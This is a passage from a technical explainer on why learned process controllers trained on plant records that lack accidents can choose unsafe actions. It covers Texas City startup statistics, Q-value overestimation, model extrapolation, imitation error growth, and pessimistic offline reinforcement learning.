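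Using the near misses does not lower the bound, even though there were many of them. An overflow requires the level to go above the transmitter's range and then keep rising. The first step happened in 14 of the 18 earlier startups, which gives a decent estimate of its probability. None of those 14 overflowed, so the record again gives only an upper bound for the second step, about 19 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 15 percent, the same as before.

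Splitting the accident into steps would help if the record showed how high the level rose each time. If it had passed 20 feet in ten startups, 40 feet in three and 80 feet in none, an engineer could make a rough guess at how often it would reach 170 feet. The CSB found that the level in the earlier startups never rose as high as it did on 23 March, but the transmitter could not show how high it rose.

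The number of accidents in the record also depends on which events one counts. This tower had no explosions in those five years, but the CSB found eight serious releases or fires between 1994 and 2004 at the drum and stack that served it. Two were fires, and six produced clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level that happened not to ignite. In one of these incidents, in February 1994, a different tower in the same unit overfilled while its level reading stayed at 91 percent. An engineer who trained a controller only on the raffinate splitter's startups since 2000 would have missed this incident, the closest precedent.

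### Startups that are not separate trials

The bound of 15 percent assumes that the 18 startups were independent and alike, and neither was really true.

Many conditions were the same at each startup. The engineering data sheet for the level transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid, and operators passed on their methods to one another. The startups were therefore largely repeated tests of one habit, sending liquid out before the tower filled. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if an operator didn't do so. As an invented simplification, if the startups came in groups of three with the same crew and conditions, and the three startups in each group always had the same outcome, there would be only six independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to 39 percent.

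The plant also changed. Until 2003 the relief valves opened at 70 psi or slightly above. BP then reset them to between 40 and 42 psi because corrosion had weakened the tower. A startup that reached 50 psi in 2001 would have left the valves shut, while the same pressure in 2004 would have sent material to the drum and its open stack. In the same year as the reset, BP gave the one control-room operator running this unit a third unit to run, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's announcement of its final report (2007). If only nine of the 18 startups (again an invented number) came after these changes, and only those nine count as evidence about the later plant, the bound is 28 percent.

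Several years of normal operation between startups, even without an accident, provide little evidence that the startups are safe. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of its operating data in 1996 and concluded that incidents were ten times as likely during startups as during normal operation.

The harm an accident would do can also change without leaving a trace in the historian. In early 2005 contractors were working on neighbouring units, and BP had placed trailers for them as close as 121 feet from the drum. All 15 people who died were in or near those trailers. A release of the same size at another time might have killed nobody, so even a perfect record of past releases would not have given the right penalty for this one.

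A learned controller would be a further change, since it would replace the operators whose judgement was part of every earlier startup. Even if it behaved exactly as they did, the 18 accident-free startups would still be consistent with an accident risk of up to 15 percent per startup. If it behaved differently, those startups would not count towards its safety record.

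## How does missing accident data lead a controller to unsafe actions?

Missing accident data can lead a controller to unsafe actions in several ways, and which ones matter depends on how it learns. Nearly all of them apply to offline reinforcement learning. Some do not apply to behaviour cloning, but it has a serious problem of its own.

### Losses that have not happened yet

Suppose that running the polymer reactor hotter earns 1 extra unit of profit an hour, but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of a runaway that costs 50,000 units. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The true value of running hot, in units per hour, is

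$$1-\frac{50{,}000}{10{,}000}=-4$$

so the plant shouldn't do it.

Suppose the record contains 5,000 hours of hot running, or about seven months. The chance that it contains no runaway is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If there is none, the learner averages 5,000 profits of 1 unit and estimates that running hot is worth 1 unit an hour. The estimate looks precise because every hour gave the same result.

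| Runaways in 5,000 hours | Chance | Estimated value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | +1 |
| 1 | 30% | −9 |
| 2 | 8% | −19 |
| 3 or more | 1% | −29 or lower |

These estimates average −4 over many identical plants, so the method is statistically unbiased. But no single plant's estimate is −4, and most estimates have the wrong sign. The records engineers use to train controllers are probably worse than the table suggests, because a plant that has lost a reactor may close, rebuild or stop running hot.

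Running hot loses money overall if the risk of a runaway is above 1 in 50,000 an hour. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk that high takes about 150,000 hours, or 17 years, of hot running without a runaway. After 5,000 hours without one, the upper bound on the risk is 6 in 10,000 an hour, and at that risk running hot would lose 29 units an hour. The record is therefore consistent with anything from a gain of just under 1 unit an hour to a loss of 29.

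Adding a safety constraint does not supply the missing evidence. In a standard method that Bloor and colleagues describe, the learner adds to a separate total whenever the plant enters an unsafe region, such as temperatures above a maximum, and must keep the expected total below a threshold. If the record contains no visits to the unsafe region, nothing is ever added to that total, and the learner has no evidence that any policy would break the constraint. Even with good data, the constraint holds only on average over many runs, which Bloor and colleagues consider too weak for most plants because they need to stay within their limits at every step.

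Offline reinforcement learning is the most prone to this error. An MPC with a hand-written temperature limit avoids it, as long as its model predicts temperatures well. Behaviour cloning never calculates a value, but the operators it copies may have drawn the same conclusion from the same 5,000 uneventful hours, much as the operators at Texas City had come to accept high levels. Reinforcement learning in a simulator does better if the simulator includes the runaway, because 10,000 hours are easy to simulate.

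### Values for actions nobody tried

In the hot-reactor example, the learner bases its estimate on 5,000 hours of data, but it also assigns values to many actions for which it has no data.

Q-learning, the basis of many offline methods, goes through the record row by row. For each row it adjusts Q(s,a) towards a target, in which *s′* is the next state:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions that no operator ever took there. For those actions, the neural network extrapolates the value of Q. Some of these values will be too high and others too low, and taking the maximum tends to pick one that is too high.

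If ten untried actions are all truly worth 100 points, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 115. With a hundred untried actions, it will average about 125. The action with the highest estimate is no better than the others, but its value is overestimated the most.

The error then spreads, because the inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the state before it. If taking the maximum adds 2 points of overestimate each time, the total overestimate *B* settles where

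$$B=0.9\,(B+2)$$

which gives 18 points when γ is 0.9. If every action were overestimated by 18 points, their ranking would stay the same and no harm would follow. The trouble comes when the errors differ. In the earlier start-up example, adding initiator gained 5 points and, at the higher risk, cost about 7 on average, so an error of a few points on one of the two actions would be enough to reverse the choice.

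*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025), a study of reactor start-ups and changes of paper grade, calls this "gross value overestimation" and warns that the resulting policies exploit value that doesn't exist. It adds that the usual ways of stabilising Q-learning, including very large amounts of training data, reduce the overestimation only slightly. Many algorithms also train a second network, the actor, to output the action with the highest Q, and the actor can make the problem worse by drifting towards the regions where Q is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, describes the same cascade of errors.

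In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller corrects such mistakes by trying the overvalued action, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate. But Durkin and colleagues rule out running a partly trained controller on a production plant, for safety and economic reasons. An overvalued action may therefore not be tested on a real plant until the finished controller takes it.

Any dataset with gaps can lead to overestimates of an action's value. These overestimates are dangerous when accidents are missing, because the actions that operators avoid include the ones that would cause accidents. For example, operators don't add a large dose of initiator at 358 K because they know it could cause an accident, so the data contains no examples of that action. A plain Q-learning algorithm doesn't treat this absence as a warning, though pessimistic algorithms try to. Behaviour cloning doesn't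 have this problem, because it doesn't choose actions by maximising Q.

### Plant models outside their data

An MPC with a learned plant model has a similar weakness. It searches many sequences of actions for the one with the best predicted result. If the model overestimates how good the result of some sequence will be, the search is likely to pick that sequence.

A model can fit data from mild conditions almost perfectly and still fail to predict thermal runaway, for example. In the hypothetical reactor below, the coolant is at 340 K and removes 10 units of heat for each degree the tank is above that temperature. The heat from the reaction grows by 36 percent for every 5 K rise in tank temperature. An engineer has data from 345 to 355 K and fits a straight line to the heat released.

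| Temperature (K) | Heat released | Heat released according to the model | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 74 | 72 | 50 |
| 350 | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| 355 | 136 | 134 | 150 |
| 360 | 185 | 166 | 200 |
| 365 | 252 | 197 | 250 |
| 370 | 342 | 228 | 300 |

The model's error never exceeds about 3 units over the range covered by the data, where the reactor is stable. At 355 K the jacket removes more heat than the reaction releases, so the temperature falls back towards 350 K, as the model predicts.

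At 370 K the reaction releases 42 units more heat than the jacket removes, so the temperature keeps climbing. The model instead predicts that cooling exceeds heat release by 72 units and that the reactor will return to normal by itself. It would not predict a runaway at any temperature, because its straight line for heat release rises more slowly than the line for heat removal. An MPC that uses this model would treat a brief excursion to 370 K as harmless and might plan one to speed up a start-up.

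Testing the model on other data from the same record wouldn't reveal the problem, since those data also lie between 345 and 355 K. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, doesn't necessarily help, because many networks consist of piecewise linear units and also continue in a straight line far enough from the data.

A hard limit at 360 K reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The limit would keep planned temperatures below the region where the model fails worst, but the model already underestimates the heat at 360 K by 19 units, so the reactor could pass the limit while the predicted temperature stays below it. Wu and colleagues note that using a learned model outside its training conditions can lead to instability as well as poor performance. They also note that the basic MPC formulation doesn't always stabilise a plant, so engineers need further safeguards even with a good model.

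Differences in scale can cause the same kind of error. Box (1957) observed that the best operating conditions on a small scale usually give only a first approximation to the best conditions on the plant. For heat, the direction of the error is predictable. A reactor ten times as large in every dimension holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much wall for cooling. A model learned on a pilot reactor would therefore overestimate the cooling in the larger reactor unless someone corrected it.

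Offline methods that train a policy inside a learned model inherit all of these problems. Hybrid models are less affected if their known physics includes how reaction rates depend on temperature. Simulators have the same weakness wherever their equations or constants are based on mild conditions.

### Small mistakes that add up

A cloned controller has no value function or plant model to exploit. It learns what operators do in the states they reach, but its own mistakes take it into other states.

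Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If *J*(π) is the expected total cost of the clone and *J*(π*) that of the expert, then

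$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of steps, *T*, because one mistake can lead to many more. At each step, the clone has a chance of about ε of leaving the states the expert visited. After that, the measured error rate no longer applies, and in the worst case the clone is wrong at every remaining step. Each of the *T* steps can therefore start a run of up to *T* wrong steps.

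A start-up of the simulated reactor can last 100 hours, or 200 half-hour steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the clone would make 0.2 mistakes per start-up on average if no mistake led to another. The bound allows an extra loss of 200² × 0.001 = 40, equivalent to being completely wrong for 40 of the 200 steps. Doubling the length of the start-up would quadruple the bound.

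Quadratic growth is a worst case, though *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do reach it. On a plant, much depends on whether a mistake is easy to undo. If the clone adds slightly too much initiator at 350 K, the reactor may drift to 352 K, where the record has plenty of examples of operators bringing it back. If it drifts to 358 K, there may be no examples of recovery. Operators seldom let the reactor get that hot, and skilled operators do so even less often, which leaves the clone fewer recoveries to learn from. A trip may have ended some of the few excursions that did occur, and an engineer may have deleted the others from the record.

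Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the cloned controller run, ask the expert what they would have done in each state it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again. They tested it on two video games, where a crash does no harm. On a reactor, it would mean letting a half-trained controller drive the temperature up while an operator recorded the correct response.

The bound is based on counting mistakes, which suits a choice between a few distinct actions. A coolant setting can take any value in a range, so a clone's setting nearly always differs slightly from the operator's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a hypothetical error of 0.05 K that grows by 10 percent per step would reach almost 6 K after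 50 steps.

This can happen even if the plant is stable and disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible plants, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner doesn't have enough data to tell which plant it has, so any controller that copies the expert closely will be unstable on one of them.

The result applies to both offline reinforcement learning and cloning, as long as the learned policy is smooth and has no randomness that depends on the state. If the plant itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. A reactor beyond its runaway threshold is unstable in roughly this sense, because a small rise in temperature leads to a larger one.

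It is much less clear how often real plants behave like these worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated system they had built to be hard. Sending that system no control signal eventually worked better than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself. The best learned policies committed to four or eight actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this technique in more detail. On a reactor with half-hour steps, however, a controller using it would ignore new measurements for two to four hours.

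Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning keeps its errors under control if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the normal path. This suggests that records of mild upsets from which operators recovered are some of the most useful data in a plant's historian, yet engineers often delete them.

### Operators who make danger look harmless

Sometimes the record does include dangerous states, but they appear safe because operators dealt with them. The best-known example comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the systems learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk than other patients.

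The pattern arose because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which describes the same case, adds that people with asthma probably also notice trouble breathing earlier and seek help sooner.

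The rule correctly predicted what would happen under the usual care, but using it to guide treatment could have killed people, because a hospital might have sent asthma patients home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model.

A similar error could easily arise on the polymer reactor. Suppose that whenever the temperature reaches 357 K, the control-room operator radios a colleague, who opens a manual valve to send extra water through the jacket. The historian doesn't record this valve, so it stores only a temperature of 357 K, no change to the initiator feed or the coolant setting, and a temperature of 352 K half an hour later. A plant model trained on a few dozen such rows will predict that a reactor at 357 K cools down by itself. Offline reinforcement learning will give a high value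 to doing nothing, and a cloned controller will do nothing because the operators appear to have done nothing. This becomes dangerous when the colleague is busy elsewhere or the plant no longer employs anyone to open the valve.

If the historian does store the extra cooling, the error is less severe. Cloning then works well because it copies the response. The other methods can learn that the temperature falls after extra cooling at 357 K. But if operators always add the cooling, the record has the same gap as the reflux data from the distillation column, and the learner has to estimate the value of doing nothing without data.

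Operators may also respond to something that the plant doesn't measure. *Use and Abuse of Regression* (Box, 1966) gives the example of a chemical process whose operators raised the pressure to suppress frothing. The frothing came from an unsuspected impurity, which also lowered the yield. High pressure and low yield therefore went together in the record, although the pressure had no effect on the yield. An optimiser trained on these data would lower the pressure to improve the yield, which would make the frothing worse and leave the yield unchanged.

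Box distinguished between predicting a process while it continues to run as before and predicting the effect of changing it, for example by installing a learned controller. An ordinary record can support the first kind of prediction without supporting the second.

Interventions don't always make data misleading. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that many research datasets come from competent controllers or from runs in which someone stepped in before a catastrophe, and that such data can help some learners.

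### Upsets cut out of the record

Engineers can also create false evidence of safety when they clean the data. Most offline methods and learned plant models need the state that followed each action. If an engineer deletes an upset and the software joins the data on either side, the last state before the upset appears to lead directly to the first state after it.

In this invented example, an engineer deletes everything from 15:00 until the plant is running normally again at 20:00.

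| Time | Temperature (K) | Change in initiator feed | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 353 | +0.2 kg/h | Yes |
| 14:30 | 356 | +0.2 kg/h | Yes |
| 15:00 | 359 | None | No |
| 15:30 | 361 (reactor trips) | Feed shut off | No |
| 16:00 to 19:30 | Cooling and restart | Various | No |
| 20:00 | 350 | None | Yes |

If the software pairs each remaining row with the one below it, it pairs 14:30 with 20:00. The training data then show the controller adding initiator at 356 K and the temperature returning to its setpoint of 350 K half an hour later, when in fact a trip occurred an hour after that action.

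A plant model trained on this row learns that adding initiator cools a hot reactor. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem. If, after the deletion, an engineer computed the simulated reactor's reward for shrinking the error, the extra initiator would get credit for removing an error of 6 K.

A few such rows can do a lot of harm. With 60 upsets in five years, a record of about 87,600 half-hours would contain 60 false transitions. That is less than 0.1 percent of the record, so the average error on a test set would hardly change. But there may be very few other rows in which someone added initiator at 356 K, so the false rows could be most of the evidence about what happens when someone does.

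The engineer can easily prevent this error by checking the time stamps and discarding any pair of rows that aren't exactly half an hour apart. The upset is still missing, but the data no longer contain a false recovery. Companies that remove upsets from their training data, such as Imubit, can avoid this particular problem in the same way.

Marking the row at 14:30 as the end of a run can make the states just before an upset look unusually good. The learner counts no rewards or costs after a run ends, so if the scores are costs, as in Bloor and colleagues' notation, a run that stops early has a lower total cost than one that continues.

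False transitions don't affect plain behaviour cloning, since it uses only the state and the action. A clone that takes several past measurements as input could still learn the wrong action from a sequence that runs across the join.

### Sensor failures that the record lacks

A record can also lack events that make sensors unreliable. *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Arnold and Toner, 2021), gives a fictional example. A chemical company trains a model on millions of hours of operating data to tell when it is safe to open the exhaust vents. The system works well for months and staff come to trust it. Then a windstorm disrupts several sensors, the model continues to classify conditions as safe, and the operators leave the vents open. An unscheduled production run releases chlorine, which drifts towards the city.

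The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but the fault it describes is plausible. The readings presumably matched the real conditions during all those hours, so the model couldn't have learned what false readings look like. The level transmitter at Texas City shows that real instruments can mislead in this way. More years of normal data wouldn't help with such a fault, and it could affect any of the four types of controller.

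### Why optimisation moves a plant towards its limits

A controller that kept the reactor close to 350 K would seldom meet most of these problems. But companies usually install learned controllers to increase profit, and the most profitable conditions often lie near a safety or quality limit. A hotter reactor works faster, and a higher feed rate gives more product, until the process becomes unsafe or the product is spoiled. Operators keep a margin below the limit because they can't hold the plant perfectly steady, and much of an optimiser's potential gain comes from shrinking that margin.

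Operators feel the same pressure. According to Durkin and colleagues, every minute of a change between polymer grades produces waste, so operators sometimes overshoot or undershoot a setpoint to finish sooner, which risks violating a limit. The same paper cites reports from polyethylene plants where MPC made these changes 25 to 50 percent faster and raised throughput by about 7 percent.

The data become sparse very quickly in the direction that the optimiser moves the setpoint. If temperatures follow a bell curve with the earlier invented mean of 350 K and standard deviation of 2 K, a five-year record would contain about 2,000 half-hours above 354 K, 120 above 356 K and three above 358 K. If profit also rises steadily with temperature up to the trip at 360 K, the most profitable setpoint is in the region with only a handful of rows. The controller's estimates are therefore close to guesswork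 at the setpoints that its objective favours, even though they are excellent at 350 K, where there is little profit to gain.

Moving closer to the limit also means the trip is needed more often. Suppose the learned controller halves the standard deviation to 1 K and uses the steadier temperature to raise the setpoint to 356 K. The trip point of 360 K is now four standard deviations above the setpoint instead of five. If the temperature still follows a bell curve, the reactor would go above 360 K about 110 times as often as before, even though a chart of its temperature would look much steadier.

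## Can training only on safe data keep a controller safe?

Gaps in a plant's record can also help protect the plant. Operators of the polymer reactor keep away from 365 K because they know the reaction runs away there, so the record has no rows at that temperature. A controller that avoided everything missing from the record would keep away too. If this works, an engineer can train a safe controller without any accident data.

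Keeping a controller safe by training only on safe data requires more than copying the operators, because a controller that imitates them can make small mistakes that lead to situations the data doesn't cover. Training also has to discourage actions that would lead to such situations several steps later. Pessimistic training methods are designed to do this by assigning low value to actions and situations that the data doesn't cover.

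### How pessimism works

An offline algorithm can't test optimistic values for untried actions, a danger that *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also describes, so a pessimistic one assumes the worst about them. The simplest version subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the action appears in the record:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\tilde Q(s,a)-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here Q̃ is the value estimated from the data, *n*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the record contains action *a* in state *s*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses a square root because the typical error of an average over *n* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With β at 20 (an invented value), an action with 2,500 examples loses 0.4 points, one with 100 loses 2, and one with four loses 10. An action with no examples gets the lowest possible value. These low values enter the targets for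 earlier states, so actions that lead towards states with little data lose value as well.

Counting works when there are few distinct states. The simulated reactor's state has nine continuous numbers, so almost every row is unique and nearly every count would be one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes as conservative value learning, doesn't need counts. For each recorded state and action, it adds a term to the error that training tries to reduce:

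$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\right)$$

The sum covers all possible actions *a′*, and its logarithm is close to the highest Q among them. Training therefore pushes down the highest value and pushes up the value of the recorded action. If the recorded action has a value of 10 and two untried actions have values of 10 and 14, the bracket comes to about 4, and nearly all the downward push falls on the action valued at 14. The factor α sets the strength of both pushes.

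Another approach is to fall back on the old controller. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) sets a minimum number of times an action must appear in the data. If an action appears fewer times, the new controller must take it exactly as often as the old one did. Suppose the minimum is 40 and, at 356 K, the old controller held the initiator feed steady 140 times, cut it 50 times and increased it 10 times (invented numbers). At that temperature, the new controller must still increase the feed 5 percent of the time. The other 95 percent of the time, it either holds or cuts the feed, whichever has the higher estimated value.

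This preserves the old controller's rare bad actions. A looser version lets the new controller take poorly covered actions less often than the old one did, but never more often. This version loses the mathematical guarantee, though Laroche and colleagues found that it was even safer in their tests and performed better in most of them.

Here, "safe" means only that, with high probability, the new controller's expected return will fall below the old one's by no more than a set margin. This guarantee doesn't rule out any particular hazard, and it needs a great deal of data. One of the paper's test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four actions. According to the paper's formula, certifying a fully optimised policy on this grid to within a tenth of the maximum return, with 95 percent confidence, would take about eight million examples of every action in every square. In the paper's experiments,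 the minimum count is a chosen setting.

The method also requires a description of the old controller, which usually nobody at a plant can write down. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) instead estimated the old controller from the data, with little loss of performance. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a limit on how far the new controller can depart from the old one, which tightens as uncertainty grows.

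### Robots trained on the wrong rewards

Pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues replaced every reward in fixed datasets from simulated robots with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 controllers using five algorithms.

The most striking results come from Hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward quickly without falling. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm that evaluates each policy using the least favourable value function that still roughly fits the data. A score of 0 is equivalent to acting at random, and 100 to an expert. The "medium" data come from a moderately skilled controller, and the "mixed" data from many controllers of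 different skill.

| Hopper data | Recorded runs | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: score | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Medium: steps per run | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Random actions: score | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Random actions: steps per run | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Mixed: score | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
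| Mixed: steps per run | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

The true reward is higher when the controller stays up and moves forward, so negating it rewards falling over immediately. Yet on the medium data, the controllers trained with the negated reward rarely fell, and they scored higher than those trained with the true reward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". Falls cut the recorded runs short, so a controller can stay inside the data for long only by not falling. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm assigns a higher value to staying inside the data than to any reward it could gain by leaving. In the medium data, longer runs also scored higher, so controllers that avoided falling scored well.

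The mixed data contain many ways of staying upright, some of them slow. Controllers trained with wrong rewards still survived for over 900 steps but scored far below the controller trained with the true reward. HalfCheetah, a robot whose runs never end early, had no such pattern to exploit. On HalfCheetah's medium data, ATAC scored 41 to 43 with wrong rewards, about the same as cloning, and 51 with the true reward.

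The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the medium data for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, CQL scored 81 with the true reward and 15 or less with the wrong rewards. So an engineer can't assume that every algorithm with some pessimism will keep a plant within the conditions its training data covers.

For each dataset and each kind of reward in these experiments, the researchers tried up to four settings, ran the resulting controllers in the simulator and kept the setting that did best at the true task. So even the controllers trained on negated rewards benefited from the true score. Without a simulator, an engineer would have to try each candidate on the plant to do the same.

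In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) trained an insulin controller on data from a PID controller in simulated patients with diabetes. Their method first learns a policy from a safety-focused reward, then adapts it to a patient's preferences, with a penalty for every departure from the safe policy. They kept all but one setting fixed because retuning the controller would mean testing it on a patient. The method performed well despite errors in the preference labels, though this may be due to the penalty rather than to any survival instinct.

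### A grid with lava and a key

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues shows the mechanism step by step. A program moves around a five-by-five grid for up to 20 steps. Reaching a key adds 1 point, touching lava subtracts 1 point, and every other step subtracts 0.01. In 100 of the 500 recorded runs, the program takes the best route to the key and stays there, and in the other 400 it touches the lava and stops.

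Cloning picks the most common action in each state, and these actions lead into the lava, so it scores −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic method that uses the count penalty above, gets the best possible score, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong rewards.

PEVI succeeds because each lava run ends in a state with no recorded next action, and PEVI gives such states the lowest possible value. The runs to the key continue to the last step and never reach such a state, so the key is the best remaining choice, whatever the rewards are. Moves in this grid are deterministic, so PEVI didn't need the 1/√*n* penalty here.

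A plant's record can have the same helpful pattern, because automatic shutdowns and operators cut bad runs short. But the pattern is lost unless the engineer keeps it when preparing the data. Also, unlike a plant, the grid has no disturbances that could push the program into the lava.

### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will rarely leave its data:

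$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(\text{outside the support by step }t)\le\iota$$

The number ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. A further result is that the controller will perform nearly as well as the best possible one if the data have a "positive bias", which roughly means that any policy that stays inside the data and does well on the training reward also does well on the true reward.

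The safety result doesn't need correct rewards or a positive bias. It does need several other things:

- The training rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- At least one policy never leaves the support.
- Allowing slightly more departures from the support would gain only slightly more reward.
- The recorded next states are a fair sample of what happens after each action.

A controller that stays within the support of its training data is safe if every state in that support is safe. Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe" when its data are safe. They add that the operators who produced the data need not have acted safely, because an engineer can remove the unsafe states afterwards.

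The bound discounts later steps, so it limits risk in long runs less than it seems to. With γ at 0.9 and ι at 0.01, it would allow a controller that always leaves the support at step 44, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. On the simulated reactor, step 44 is 22 hours into a start-up that can last 100 hours. With γ at 0.99, the same ι would limit the chance of leaving during the whole start-up to about 7.5 percent, which is still far too high if leaving could cause a runaway.

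To test the claim, the researchers used 16 simulated tasks in which a small robot moves around while avoiding hazards. They deleted every row with a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. The resulting controllers exceeded the cost limit in seven tasks, in one case by a factor of almost six. The best specialised method for each task, trained on all the data, including the costs, exceeded it in nine, but by a factor of 2.5 at most. Deletion therefore kept controllers within the limit about as often as the alternatives did, but its worst failures were worse. The limit also allowed a total cost of about 34 per run, so a controller could stay within it while repeatedly entering hazards.

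### Where the argument fails on a plant

The assumption that some policy never leaves the support is hard to satisfy on a plant. If an engineer deletes every upset from the reactor's record and a cooling pump later fails, the temperature will leave the support whatever the controller does, and the theorem will no longer apply.

Pessimism gives little guidance in states the data don't cover. Under the count rule, every action at an unrecorded 359 K has the same lowest value, so the controller has no basis for cutting the initiator feed rather than increasing it. CQL still ranks the actions, but by extrapolation. The method of Laroche and colleagues returns control to the old controller, which is better if the old controller exists as a program, but an estimate of the operators' behaviour would also have no data at 359 K.

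*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) gives some evidence of this weakness. It compared controllers trained offline with controllers that had learned by trial and error, using simulated legged robots whose actions were disturbed. When the disturbances were chosen to do harm (adversarial), the offline controllers lost more reward, and on a robot called Ant their average reward fell below zero. Under random disturbances on another robot, Hopper, the two kinds did equally well. Small random noise in a plant may therefore cause little trouble, but a failed pump could be more like the adversarial case because it pushes the temperature the same way for hours.

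Pessimism also fails when the record contains much hazardous operation that ended well by chance. At Texas City, operators let the liquid rise above the range of the level transmitter in most startups, so a controller that stayed inside that record would do the same. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for intensive care, warns of a similar problem, "superstitious learning", because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment.

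The earlier example of hot running shows why the count penalty misses this. The record had 5,000 hours of hot running without a runaway, and every hour earned 1 unit, so an engineer who set β from the spread in those results would set it to zero. With runaways included, the true standard deviation is about 500 units an hour. Setting β to 500 gives a penalty of 500/√5,000, or about 7 units, which lowers the estimate from +1 to −6 and correctly rejects hot running. But the engineer can't estimate that standard deviation from a record without runaways.

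A missing measurement can make a dangerous state look familiar. The reactor has no instrument for unreacted initiator, which breaks down more slowly in a cold tank and so builds up. The record may contain hundreds of cases in which operators safely added initiator at 352 K, all when the tank held little unreacted initiator. After a cold spell, the tank could hold much more at the same readings. The count of matching cases would still be in the hundreds, so the penalty would be small.

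Changes to the plant have the same effect. In the earlier hypothetical reactor, the jacket removed 10 units of heat for each degree above the coolant's 340 K. Suppose fouling reduces this to 8. At 350 K the jacket then removes only 80 of the reaction's 100 units, so the temperature rises. At 355 K it removes 120 units while the reaction releases 136, so the temperature keeps rising. The record may have thousands of rows in which leaving the coolant at 340 K was harmless, so under pessimism this would still count as one of the safest actions available. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller that keeps updating its plant model to follow changes such as a catalyst losing activity, but training once on a fixed record includes no such correction.

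### How to record a trip

Whether a controller learns to avoid trips from a record depends on how the engineer codes the trips. In an invented example, a reactor is at 358 K. Normal running earns 1 point a step, which is worth 10 points in total with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Holding the feed steady returns the reactor to normal and is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 points. Adding initiator earns 2 points and trips the reactor.

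The table gives the value each learner assigns to adding initiator. Where there are no data, the plain learner extrapolates a value of 12 and the pessimistic learner uses −1,000. To keep the example simple, the pessimistic learner has no count penalty.

| How the engineer codes the trip | Plain learner | Pessimistic learner |
|---|---|---|
| End of the run, with a penalty of 1,000 | −998 | −998 |
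| End of the run, without a penalty | 2 | 2 |
| Data stop at the trip, with no end mark | 12.8 | −898 |
| Row deleted | 12 | −1,000 |
| Trip deleted and the row joined to the restart | 11 | 11 |

A controller will add initiator wherever the value is above 10. Both learners learn to avoid the trip if it is coded as a terminal failure, with an end mark and a large penalty. If the row is deleted, the plain learner learns nothing about the danger, and the pessimistic learner avoids the action only because it is missing from the data. Joining the row to the restart creates a false recovery that misleads both learners.

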